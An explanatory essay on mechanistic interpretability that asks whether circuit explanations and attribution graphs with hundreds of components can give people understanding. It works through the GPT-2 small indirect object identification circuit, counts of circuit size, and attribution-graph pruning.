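# The surveyability of circuit explanations with hundreds of components

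## Circuit explanations and the argument from size

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb, in terms of the network's internal parts and the connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, have been producing such explanations for language models since the early 2020s. Engineers specify how a network learns, but they don't design the mechanisms that develop during training, so people have to study the trained network to find out how it works, much as biologists study an organism.

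Some circuit explanations are short, but others name hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections. It is not obvious that having such a large explanation helps a person understand the behaviour it explains. Whether it does depends on facts about networks and human memory, and also on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about.

### What a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

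Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds something to the vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for one layer as:

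vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Nothing overwrites the vector, so at the end it equals the starting vector plus what each block added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much any one block contributed.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then brings information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. For instance, a head might carry information about a sentence's subject to the position where the verb is due. The MLP works on each position separately.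 It expands the position's vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. The usual hypothesis is that this happens because a model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit explanation needs the first sense, since it is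 the things inside the network that affect one another and the output. The parts an explanation names can be heads, neurons or features, and "component" covers all of them.

### Circuits, interventions and faithfulness

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a subgraph of the graph that represents the model's whole computation, with arrows for the flow of information. Some researchers look for a circuit that accounts for a task across a whole set of sentences. The best-known example is the circuit in the language model GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Others trace the computation on a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each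 contributes to the others and to the output. In their introduction to a review of such graphs by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat the graphs as hypotheses about circuits that experiments must confirm or correct.

An invented example shows what those experiments involve. Suppose a small network has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" or "is". Its preference is the score it gives "are" minus the score it gives "is", and on this sentence the preference is +4. A researcher proposes a circuit with four components:

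- Head A copies to the last position whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural.
- Feature B becomes active when A has copied "plural", and adds 5 to the preference.
- Feature C becomes active when A has copied "singular", and subtracts 5.
- Head D responds to the nearest noun. Here that is "table", which is singular, so D subtracts 1.5. A plural noun in that place would make it add 1.5.

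The rest of the network adds 0.5, which brings the total to 4.

This explanation is still an untested hypothesis. The researcher tests it with interventions, changing a component's activity and observing what changes downstream. Switching B off should lower the preference from 4 to −1, so the network chooses "is". To test a connection, the researcher records head A's output on "The key on the table" and inserts it into a run on "The keys on the table". If the hypothesis is right, B goes inactive, C becomes active and the preference drops to −6. If the researcher inserts A's recorded output but holds B and C at their original values, the preference should not change, because in the proposed circuit A affects the network's output only through B and C.

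Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the original network, in output or under intervention. One way to measure it is to leave the circuit running and fix the other parts of the network at their average activity, which in this example favours neither verb. The preference is then 3.5, seven eighths of the original 4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related procedure, in which researchers replace components of the proposed circuit with the values the hypothesis predicts for them and measure how far performance drops.

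Definitions of faithfulness vary. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) counts a circuit as faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model. The invented circuit meets this definition even without head D, because the remaining three components give a preference of +5, which is higher than the full network's. But this smaller circuit is a worse account of the network, and anyone relying on it would not learn that a noun in the wrong place can pull the network towards the wrong verb.

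A high score also leaves some questions open. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents these measurements as a step towards formal verification, where one can prove that a model uses a specific algorithm. That seems too strong, since the measurements cover only the sentences the researcher tried. Barez and colleagues say more cautiously that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation, and that it is hard to show that the circuit is sufficient or that no other circuit would have fitted as well.

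### Knowing that an explanation is correct

Suppose all the tests on the verb circuit come out as predicted. Someone who reads only the summary, which lists the four components and the score of seven eighths, has good reason to believe that the explanation is correct, or nearly so. But only someone who works through how the parts fit together understands the behaviour by means of the explanation, and can then predict what the network will do with sentences nobody has tested. For example, in "The key on the tables", C lowers the preference and D now raises it, so the network should still choose "is", but by a smaller margin than if the last noun were singular. If A works badly, perhaps because a long clause separates the subject from the verb, D may cause an error.

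Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw much the same distinction in a footnote. They treat a system as opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of its relevant elements, but remark that opacity could instead be defined as lacking a *grasp* of those elements. Grasping an element, on their account, involves using it to draw inferences, make decisions or carry out further tasks. The reader of the summary knows the relevant elements but can do very little of this with them.

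Mathematics offers clearer cases, because the correctness of a result can be beyond serious doubt. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, consider an AI system whose workings nobody can follow and which outputs a proof too complex for any human to check. They argue that if a transparent proof-checking program accepts the proof, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true. They could know this without anyone having any idea why it is true. The philosopher Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, takes up remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao and observes that people who reach a result the slow way also learn about the tools of mathematics and how different mathematical objects relate to each other, whereas people who get the answer from an AI system may learn none of this.

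Schliesser also worries about correctness, arguing that answers without surveyable information about the steps are fragile because someone skilled still has to check them, and machines built to do the checking would also be opaque. This worry has little force against Duede and Davey's proof-checker, whose rules people know and can follow. It has more force for circuits, where researchers can only intervene on a sample of inputs and have no program that certifies the explanation conclusively.

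### The argument

With four components, a few minutes' thought will take a reader from knowing that the explanation is correct to understanding by means of it. The argument from size is that with hundreds of components nobody can make that step. It has three premises:

1. Some circuit explanations have hundreds of interacting parts.
2. No person can hold that many interacting parts in mind.
3. An explanation gives a person understanding only if that person can take it in as a whole.

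Therefore, such explanations give no person understanding.

A large circuit is, if anything, harder to survey than its number of components suggests, because the number of possible connections grows much faster. The maximum rises from 6 connections for four components ordered from input to output to 79,800 for four hundred.

An explanation with hundreds of components may still be surveyable step by step: a person could check every part in turn, given enough time. The argument from size concerns whether it is surveyable as a whole, which requires that a person can also take in how all the parts fit together. The term "surveyable" comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where it became prominent after mathematicians used a computer in the 1970s to prove the four-colour theorem, producing a proof too long for people to check by hand.

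Few philosophers seem to have applied the word "surveyable" to circuits so far. Duede and Davey come close. They note that the weights of a trained network, the numbers set by training, are open to inspection "though not surveyable", and they contrast such a network with the program behind the four-colour proof, whose workings its authors understood. But they are discussing the whole network, not an explanation extracted from it. Schliesser (2026) also discusses whole networks in a later essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, arguing that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time, and perhaps not afterwards either. Williams and colleagues, who want philosophers to take part in interpretability research, use three open problems to show what philosophy can offer: how to divide a network into parts,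 what features are, and how to detect deception. They do not include the size of the resulting explanations. Anyone who wants to state the argument therefore has to assemble it from several literatures.

The worry behind it is older than the current methods. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expected explanation to become harder, perhaps intractably so, as models grow. The nearest published relative of the full argument is AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott. Researchers, they write, want a highly detailed description of a huge model and also want it to be short enough for a person to work with, ideally within the limits of short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can grasp might run to a paragraph, less than a kilobyte.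 If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, they reason, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. And compression loses the edge cases, which is where the risks often lie. (Head D, in the invented circuit, is a part somebody might drop for the sake of brevity.)

This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of an entire model. It does not apply directly to circuits, because a circuit explanation covers one behaviour, sometimes on one prompt, and a terabyte-sized model may well do some things simply. Williams and colleagues also reject the essay's charge that mechanistic work is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and researchers don't have to explain everything at the lowest one. The argument from size needs evidence about circuit explanations themselves.

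The evidence for premise 1 consists of counts from published circuits and attribution graphs. These counts depend on choices such as whether the unit is a head or a single feature, and how weak a connection must be before the researcher deletes it. The evidence for premise 2 comes from psychology, including experiments on working memory and studies of how experts and people using diagrams handle more than working memory alone can hold.

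No experiment will settle premise 3. It has to be judged by philosophical accounts of understanding, and by cases where people already rely on reasoning too long to follow, such as computer proofs and simulations. Kästner and Crook insist that safety requires insight into how AI systems work "as a whole", but this does not imply the premise. They want an explanation of the whole system, and one person might not need to take in the whole of that explanation. One of their own examples suggests as much. The image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and that one fact made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

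There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because taking in the whole may not require holding every part in mind. Someone who has finished a long novel can understand the plot, and why the ending follows from the beginning, without having all the sentences in mind at once. If people can take in a large circuit in that way, all three premises could be true and the conclusion false. A defender of the argument has to show that people cannot do this.

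## The indirect object identification circuit and how its parts are counted

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each and about 124 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it performs indirect object identification (IOI). One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the resulting circuit as the most studied in any language model. Among circuits with more than a handful of components, it is therefore the one people should understand best.

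### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues summarise the algorithm in three steps: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They attribute this algorithm to 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced what a head sent along a particular route with what the same head produced on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. They then checked how far the model's preference for the right name fell. (Measured as in the verb example, this preference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.) They added heads with a large effect to the circuit, then used another round of patching to find the heads that fed into those.

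If we trace the computation forwards on the sentence about Mary and John, it starts at the second "John". Three duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John", giving it a large share of their weight, and record its position. A second route reaches the same result in two stages. First, two previous token heads add to "went" the information that the word before it was "John". Then four induction heads at the second "John" attend to the word right after the earlier "John", which is "went". Researchers already knew of induction heads from other work, where they help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting whatever came next last time. In this circuit, their output points to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred before.

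The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend from "to" to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. This changes the query that the next class of heads computes at "to", so that it matches "John" less well.

The next class consists of three name mover heads. With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

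The three steps account for five of the seven classes. The sixth consists of two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this limits the damage when the model is wrong. They were surprised to find the last class when they knocked out all three name movers by fixing them at their average activity. The preference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now raising the score of "Mary". They picked eight of these heads and named them backup name movers.

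### The original tests and later revisions

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they fixed every head outside the circuit at its average activity and left the MLPs running. The preference dropped by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's.

A faithful circuit can still leave things out, for instance when a model has two mechanisms and either would do the job alone. To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers had to sample. Removing random sets or whole classes produced only small differences. But when they built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap, the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original preference (the match with the faithfulness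 figure is a coincidence). So the circuit lacks something that matters a good deal once those heads are gone. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what was missing.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. Every head passed, but the standard was low, because removing a head only had to make a difference of at least 1% after a suitable set of other heads had been removed.

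A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's preference. It scored better than the 26-head circuit on faithfulness but worse on the easier completeness tests. Leaving out head D had the same effect in the invented verb circuit.

Later work has confirmed the main points of the account. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which goes through all the model's connections from output to input and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. In one run it kept nine heads, which all belong to the 2022 circuit and together suffice for the task.

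The 87% faithfulness score has proved less robust. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small, reasonable changes, such as cutting connections instead of replacing whole heads, or using activity from one other sentence instead of an average. Some variants gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The variant that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, with connections at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Even with the same method, scores varied widely from sentence to sentence. The circuit is faithful on average partly because overshoots on some sentences offset undershoots on others.

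Researchers may also have to reinterpret the backup heads. In 2022 these looked like a reserve that takes over when the name movers fail, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned this because its training randomly disabled parts of it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over. They vary an upstream signal by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through complete removal (λ = 0) to full reversal (λ = −1), and measure what each downstream part contributes to the answer. Within that range the contribution follows a nearly straight line:

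contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the signal weakens. The part responds this way all along, although the increase can look like a repair switching on. Most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in larger models. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the line, all with negative γ, and the other three remain unexplained.

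### What the three-step summary leaves out

If this circuit seems well understood, that is probably in large part because its three-step summary is short and describes what a person might do.

We can test the summary by asking what someone who knew nothing else would predict. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. According to the summary, no name should then remain, so one would expect the model to make mistakes. It did prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The summary is roughly right here, but it doesn't explain why the model still chooses correctly about three times in four. The full circuit doesn't explain that either. The S-inhibition heads now also attend to the second "Mary", which the analysis doesn't cover.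 Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

A different experiment goes against the summary. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The researchers replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences, so that either signal could be original or reversed, and found that

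preference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much. With the position reversed and the name left intact, the measured preference was −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Anyone who thought that the model simply discards a repeated name would have predicted "Mary".

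The summary also seems to cover two mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that in GPT-2 small the circuits fall into two groups, depending on which name comes first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer, "Kelly", is the second name. Four heads mark it as the second item, and a name mover uses that mark. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is the first name, so the same name mover uses more general cues about repetition and parallel structure instead. These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them from examples and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test of interpretability, but the split into two groups doesn't depend on them.

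The task also depends on components outside the 26 heads. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the model's preference for the right name to −1.1, and Wang and colleagues say they do not understand this effect. The circuit also does not explain why the model produces a name at all. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, presumably because some other word is often more likely than either name.

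Someone can recite the summary while understanding very little of the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, describes the circuit fluently and gets the main classes right. But the answer credits the work to Anthropic, when most of the researchers were at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the score of "John" directly, when they redirect the name movers' attention. Someone who believed this description of the S-inhibition heads would expect them to keep working after the name movers were removed.

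A person can predict the results of interventions from a one-page account of what each class of heads writes, at which word, and which class reads it. Few readers could list the 26 heads, and they rarely need to, because heads in the same class mostly do the same job. Understanding is weakest where they don't. The backup heads are a mixed group (one of them mainly copies the wrong name), and the sets of heads on which the circuit failed the completeness test contain heads from different classes. This gives some support to the argument from size, since the short account is inadequate where a reader would have to follow individual heads. But 26 heads is not a great many, and the problem may instead be that the circuit is missing parts.

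### Counting heads, edges and neurons

The circuit's size depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at every token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the model. As a share of heads, it is 18%. Later methods count other units. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*) adjusts all the connections together by gradient descent, whereas ACDC tests them one at a time. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to the components themselves, down to single neurons.

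| Unit | Source | Size of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Wang and colleagues | 26 of 144 |
| Edges, written out from the 2022 circuit | Conmy and colleagues | 1,041 |
| Edges kept by ACDC at a low threshold | Conmy and colleagues | 443 of 32,923 |
| Edges kept by Edge Pruning | Bhaskar and colleagues | 1.2%, or about 400 |
| Components at token positions, one sentence | Franco and colleagues | 85 on average, with 154 edges |
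| Hidden MLP neurons | Haider and colleagues | 24,564 of 36,864 |

The 1,041 edges are not much harder to learn than the 26 heads, because anyone who knows the diagram of classes, the members of each class and the rule for generating edges can write out the whole list. Wherever the diagram has an arrow, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the other, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. They then added all the links to and from the MLPs.

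Other counts reflect decisions by the researcher. Even the figure of 26 depends on one, since Wang and colleagues included backup heads with an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. ACDC found nine heads at one threshold and 443 edges at another, and the larger result includes heads that the 2022 paper never mentions. On a version of the task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges, so at least some of ACDC's edges were unnecessary. When Haider and colleagues compared three methods that each removed 96 to 97% of the edges, one kept 116 heads, Edge Pruning kept 41 and their own kept 21.

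None of their 21 heads comes from the second to the ninth layer, so the circuit has no S-inhibition, induction or previous token heads. Yet it prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does. This is probably because the method gives a deleted head the activity it has on a similar sentence with different names. If the names are in the same order in that sentence, the deleted S-inhibition heads still supply the correct position signal, which is the more important of the two signals they send. A component can therefore be left out of the count even though the model still uses its output. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of replacement activity partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

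The neuron count is the least relevant figure for the first premise of the argument from size. Haider and colleagues show that keeping those 24,564 neurons is enough to preserve performance on the task, but nobody has said what each neuron does, so they form a list of parts and not yet an explanation. The IOI circuit has dozens of parts if we count only components with a stated role. Attribution graphs, which split the network into features, give larger explanations whose parts are labeled.

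### How much of a larger model it takes to reproduce an output

A circuit for the same task need not grow with the model. With the method of Franco and colleagues, IOI circuits in Gemma-2 2B average 87 components and 215 edges, only slightly more than in GPT-2 small, though Gemma is more than fifteen times the size. An earlier version of the method gave 688 components and 7,086 edges, so much of the apparent growth was noise. However, the new version doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, which keeps the numbers down. On a different task, evaluating Boolean expressions, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, that use about 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges, which is still about 1,500 edges.

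Researchers chose these narrow tasks partly because they looked tractable. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, asked how much of a model is needed to reproduce its prediction on ordinary text. They tested ten models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on several thousand Wikipedia passages. Starting from the output, their method repeatedly adds the available edge that contributes the largest share of the vector it feeds into. It then switches off everything else and compares the prediction with the full model's.

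About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced model recovered 40 to 60% of the probability that the full model spreads over possible tokens, and recovering much more took about ten times as many edges. For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 edges in the full graph, so 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000.

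Both figures are probably too high. Judging an edge by the size of its contribution is crude, and a better method might find much smaller subgraphs. The graph also has a separate edge for every pair of token positions that a head connects, and nearly a third of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph carry a vector forward unchanged. But the method doesn't identify what any of the edges do, so a researcher would still have to turn several thousand connections into an explanation. Predictions that the model was unsure of tended to need more edges, as did rarer words, though the correlations were moderate.

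## How large attribution graphs are and how they are pruned

The parts of an attribution graph are features, and a researcher can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. This brings the graph closer to an explanation than a list of neurons or edges that are enough for a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method that most later graphs use, and the figure of hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections comes from the same paper. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and drew graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

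### Building the graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are the features. There are millions of them, but only a few are active at any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

feature activities at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at layer ℓ)

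estimated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ of (decoder weights from ℓ′ to ℓ × feature activities at ℓ′)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training reduces both the error of the estimate and a penalty on feature activity, and the penalty keeps most features inactive. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active and makes the graphs smaller, but it usually increases the error. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the 10 million features were active per token, and the error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, an average of 235 of 30 million features were active, and the error was 21.7%.

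Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a *local* replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the vectors, keeping both at the values the original model computed on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the added errors are specific to it.

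The attribution graph describes this local model. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (each at a particular token position), the errors, and the likely output tokens. The weight of an edge is

edge weight = activity of the source × virtual weight from source to target

The virtual weight adds up every route from the source to the target that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through the frozen attention heads. A feature with activity 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a target contributes 1.5 to it. Because everything else is frozen, a feature's incoming edges sum to exactly the input that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nobody knows what produced them.

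One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the first letter of each word, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

### The size of a graph before pruning

In Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at each token, so the graph for a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes. A feature can affect any feature in a later layer at the same or a later token. If the features are spread fairly evenly over the layers, there are well over a million possible edges, and doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples that number. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges.

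Graphs of this size are hard for computers to process as well as for people to read. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each feature and output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses this program but traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too many for anyone to interpret at once.

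### Pruning step by step

The pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and deletes the nodes with the least influence:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, so that an edge that lowers its target's activity counts as much as one that raises it.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to one. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
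3. Add up the influence along paths of every length. A contains the direct influences, A² those along two-step paths, and so on. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Read each node's influence on the output from the output's row of B. (If there are several output tokens, average their rows, weighted by probability.) Rank the nodes and keep the highest for as long as their combined share of all this influence stays within a threshold, by default 80%.
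5. Score each remaining edge by its share of its target's input times the target's influence on the output. Keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues call the pruning thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size that still contained the important paths.

In the invented verb circuit, the network scored "are" 4 higher than "is" on "The keys on the table". The plural feature added 5 to this difference, the head that responds to the nearest noun subtracted 1.5, and the rest of the network added 0.5. An attribution graph could show this with five nodes: the tokens "keys" and "table", the plural feature, an error node for the rest of the network, and the output. For simplicity, the output node here is the difference between the two scores, but a real graph would usually have a node for each likely token. The graph includes the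 attention heads in its edges instead of giving them nodes. The head that copies the subject's number is part of the edge from "keys" to the plural feature, and the nearest-noun head is part of the edge from "table" to the output.

Suppose the plural feature has an activity of 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from "keys" and 0.25 from the error node. Its virtual weight to the output is 2, so the edge between them has a weight of 2.5 × 2 = 5. The other edges into the output are −1.5 from "table" and 0.5 from the error node. The absolute values of all three edges add up to 7, so the plural feature's share is 5/7. "Keys" supplies nine tenths of the plural feature's input and has no other route to the output, so its influence is 0.9 × 5/7 = 9/14.

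| Node | Direct influence (A) | Through the plural feature (A²) | Total (B) | Running share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural feature | 10/14 | 0 | 10/14 | 42% |
| "keys" | 0 | 9/14 | 9/14 | 79% |
| "table" | 3/14 | 0 | 3/14 | 92% |
| Error node | 1/14 | 1/14 | 2/14 | 100% |

With the threshold at 80%, only "keys", the plural feature and the output remain. The two edges connecting them also stay, because each is now the only edge into its target. The pruned graph is a chain from "keys" to the plural feature to "are". It correctly describes the main reason the network gets this sentence right, but it lacks the edge from "table", which a 95% threshold would have kept, so it no longer shows the influence of the nearest noun.

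The ranking also differs from a ranking by effect on the output. Two features that push the output by +5 and −5 cancel out, but both score highly because the first step discards the signs. Influence is still a fair guide to a feature's importance. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.

### Small graphs and complete graphs

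Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that comes from explained nodes rather than error terms, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence that reaches the output from the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues treat nodes deleted in pruning as errors. In the verb example, pruning lowers completeness from 0.92 to 0.79 and the replacement score from 0.86 to 0.64.

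They give figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". The last column below shows the maximum possible number of edges, n(n − 1)/2 for n nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Most edges possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
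| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Completeness takes more nodes to improve as it rises. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, but going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. In a graph of this prompt with a few dozen nodes, 30 to 40% of the weighted input comes from sources the graph doesn't explain. Even 236 nodes leave 13% unexplained. Kervadec and colleagues found similar diminishing returns on ordinary text.

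These figures support the first premise of the argument from size, though less strongly than talk of tens of thousands of edges suggests. A graph needs at least 142 nodes to have 10,000 edges, and at the default setting this one has 55 nodes. For a short prompt and a simple task, hundreds of parts appear only when a researcher asks for high completeness. Longer prompts produce larger graphs, and so does studying a whole task instead of a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues, reviewing work on these graphs at several laboratories, note that such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes x + y. Ameisen and colleagues' map of the connections behind two-digit addition in the 18-layer model covered 2,931 features.

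Researchers can improve the trade-off somewhat by combining the training penalty with pruning, since both make graphs smaller. The experiments that Lindsey and colleagues present suggest training the transcoder to have roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess. Either method alone gives a lower replacement score for the same final size.

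The type of transcoder also affects path length and replacement score. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, often needs a series of near-identical features to carry information through the layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Long paths lower the replacement score in particular, because an error at any step spoils the path. On a prompt about how to contact a patent examiner, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

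The shorter graph may be less accurate, however. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works that way, which Ameisen and colleagues accept is possible, the cross-layer graph is easier to read partly because it omits a real mechanism, and the completeness score wouldn't reveal the omission.

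The method can also make a graph larger than necessary. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain many separate features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. If the helix account is right, the computation can be described briefly, and the transcoder has split it into many pieces. A high feature count is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation is complicated.

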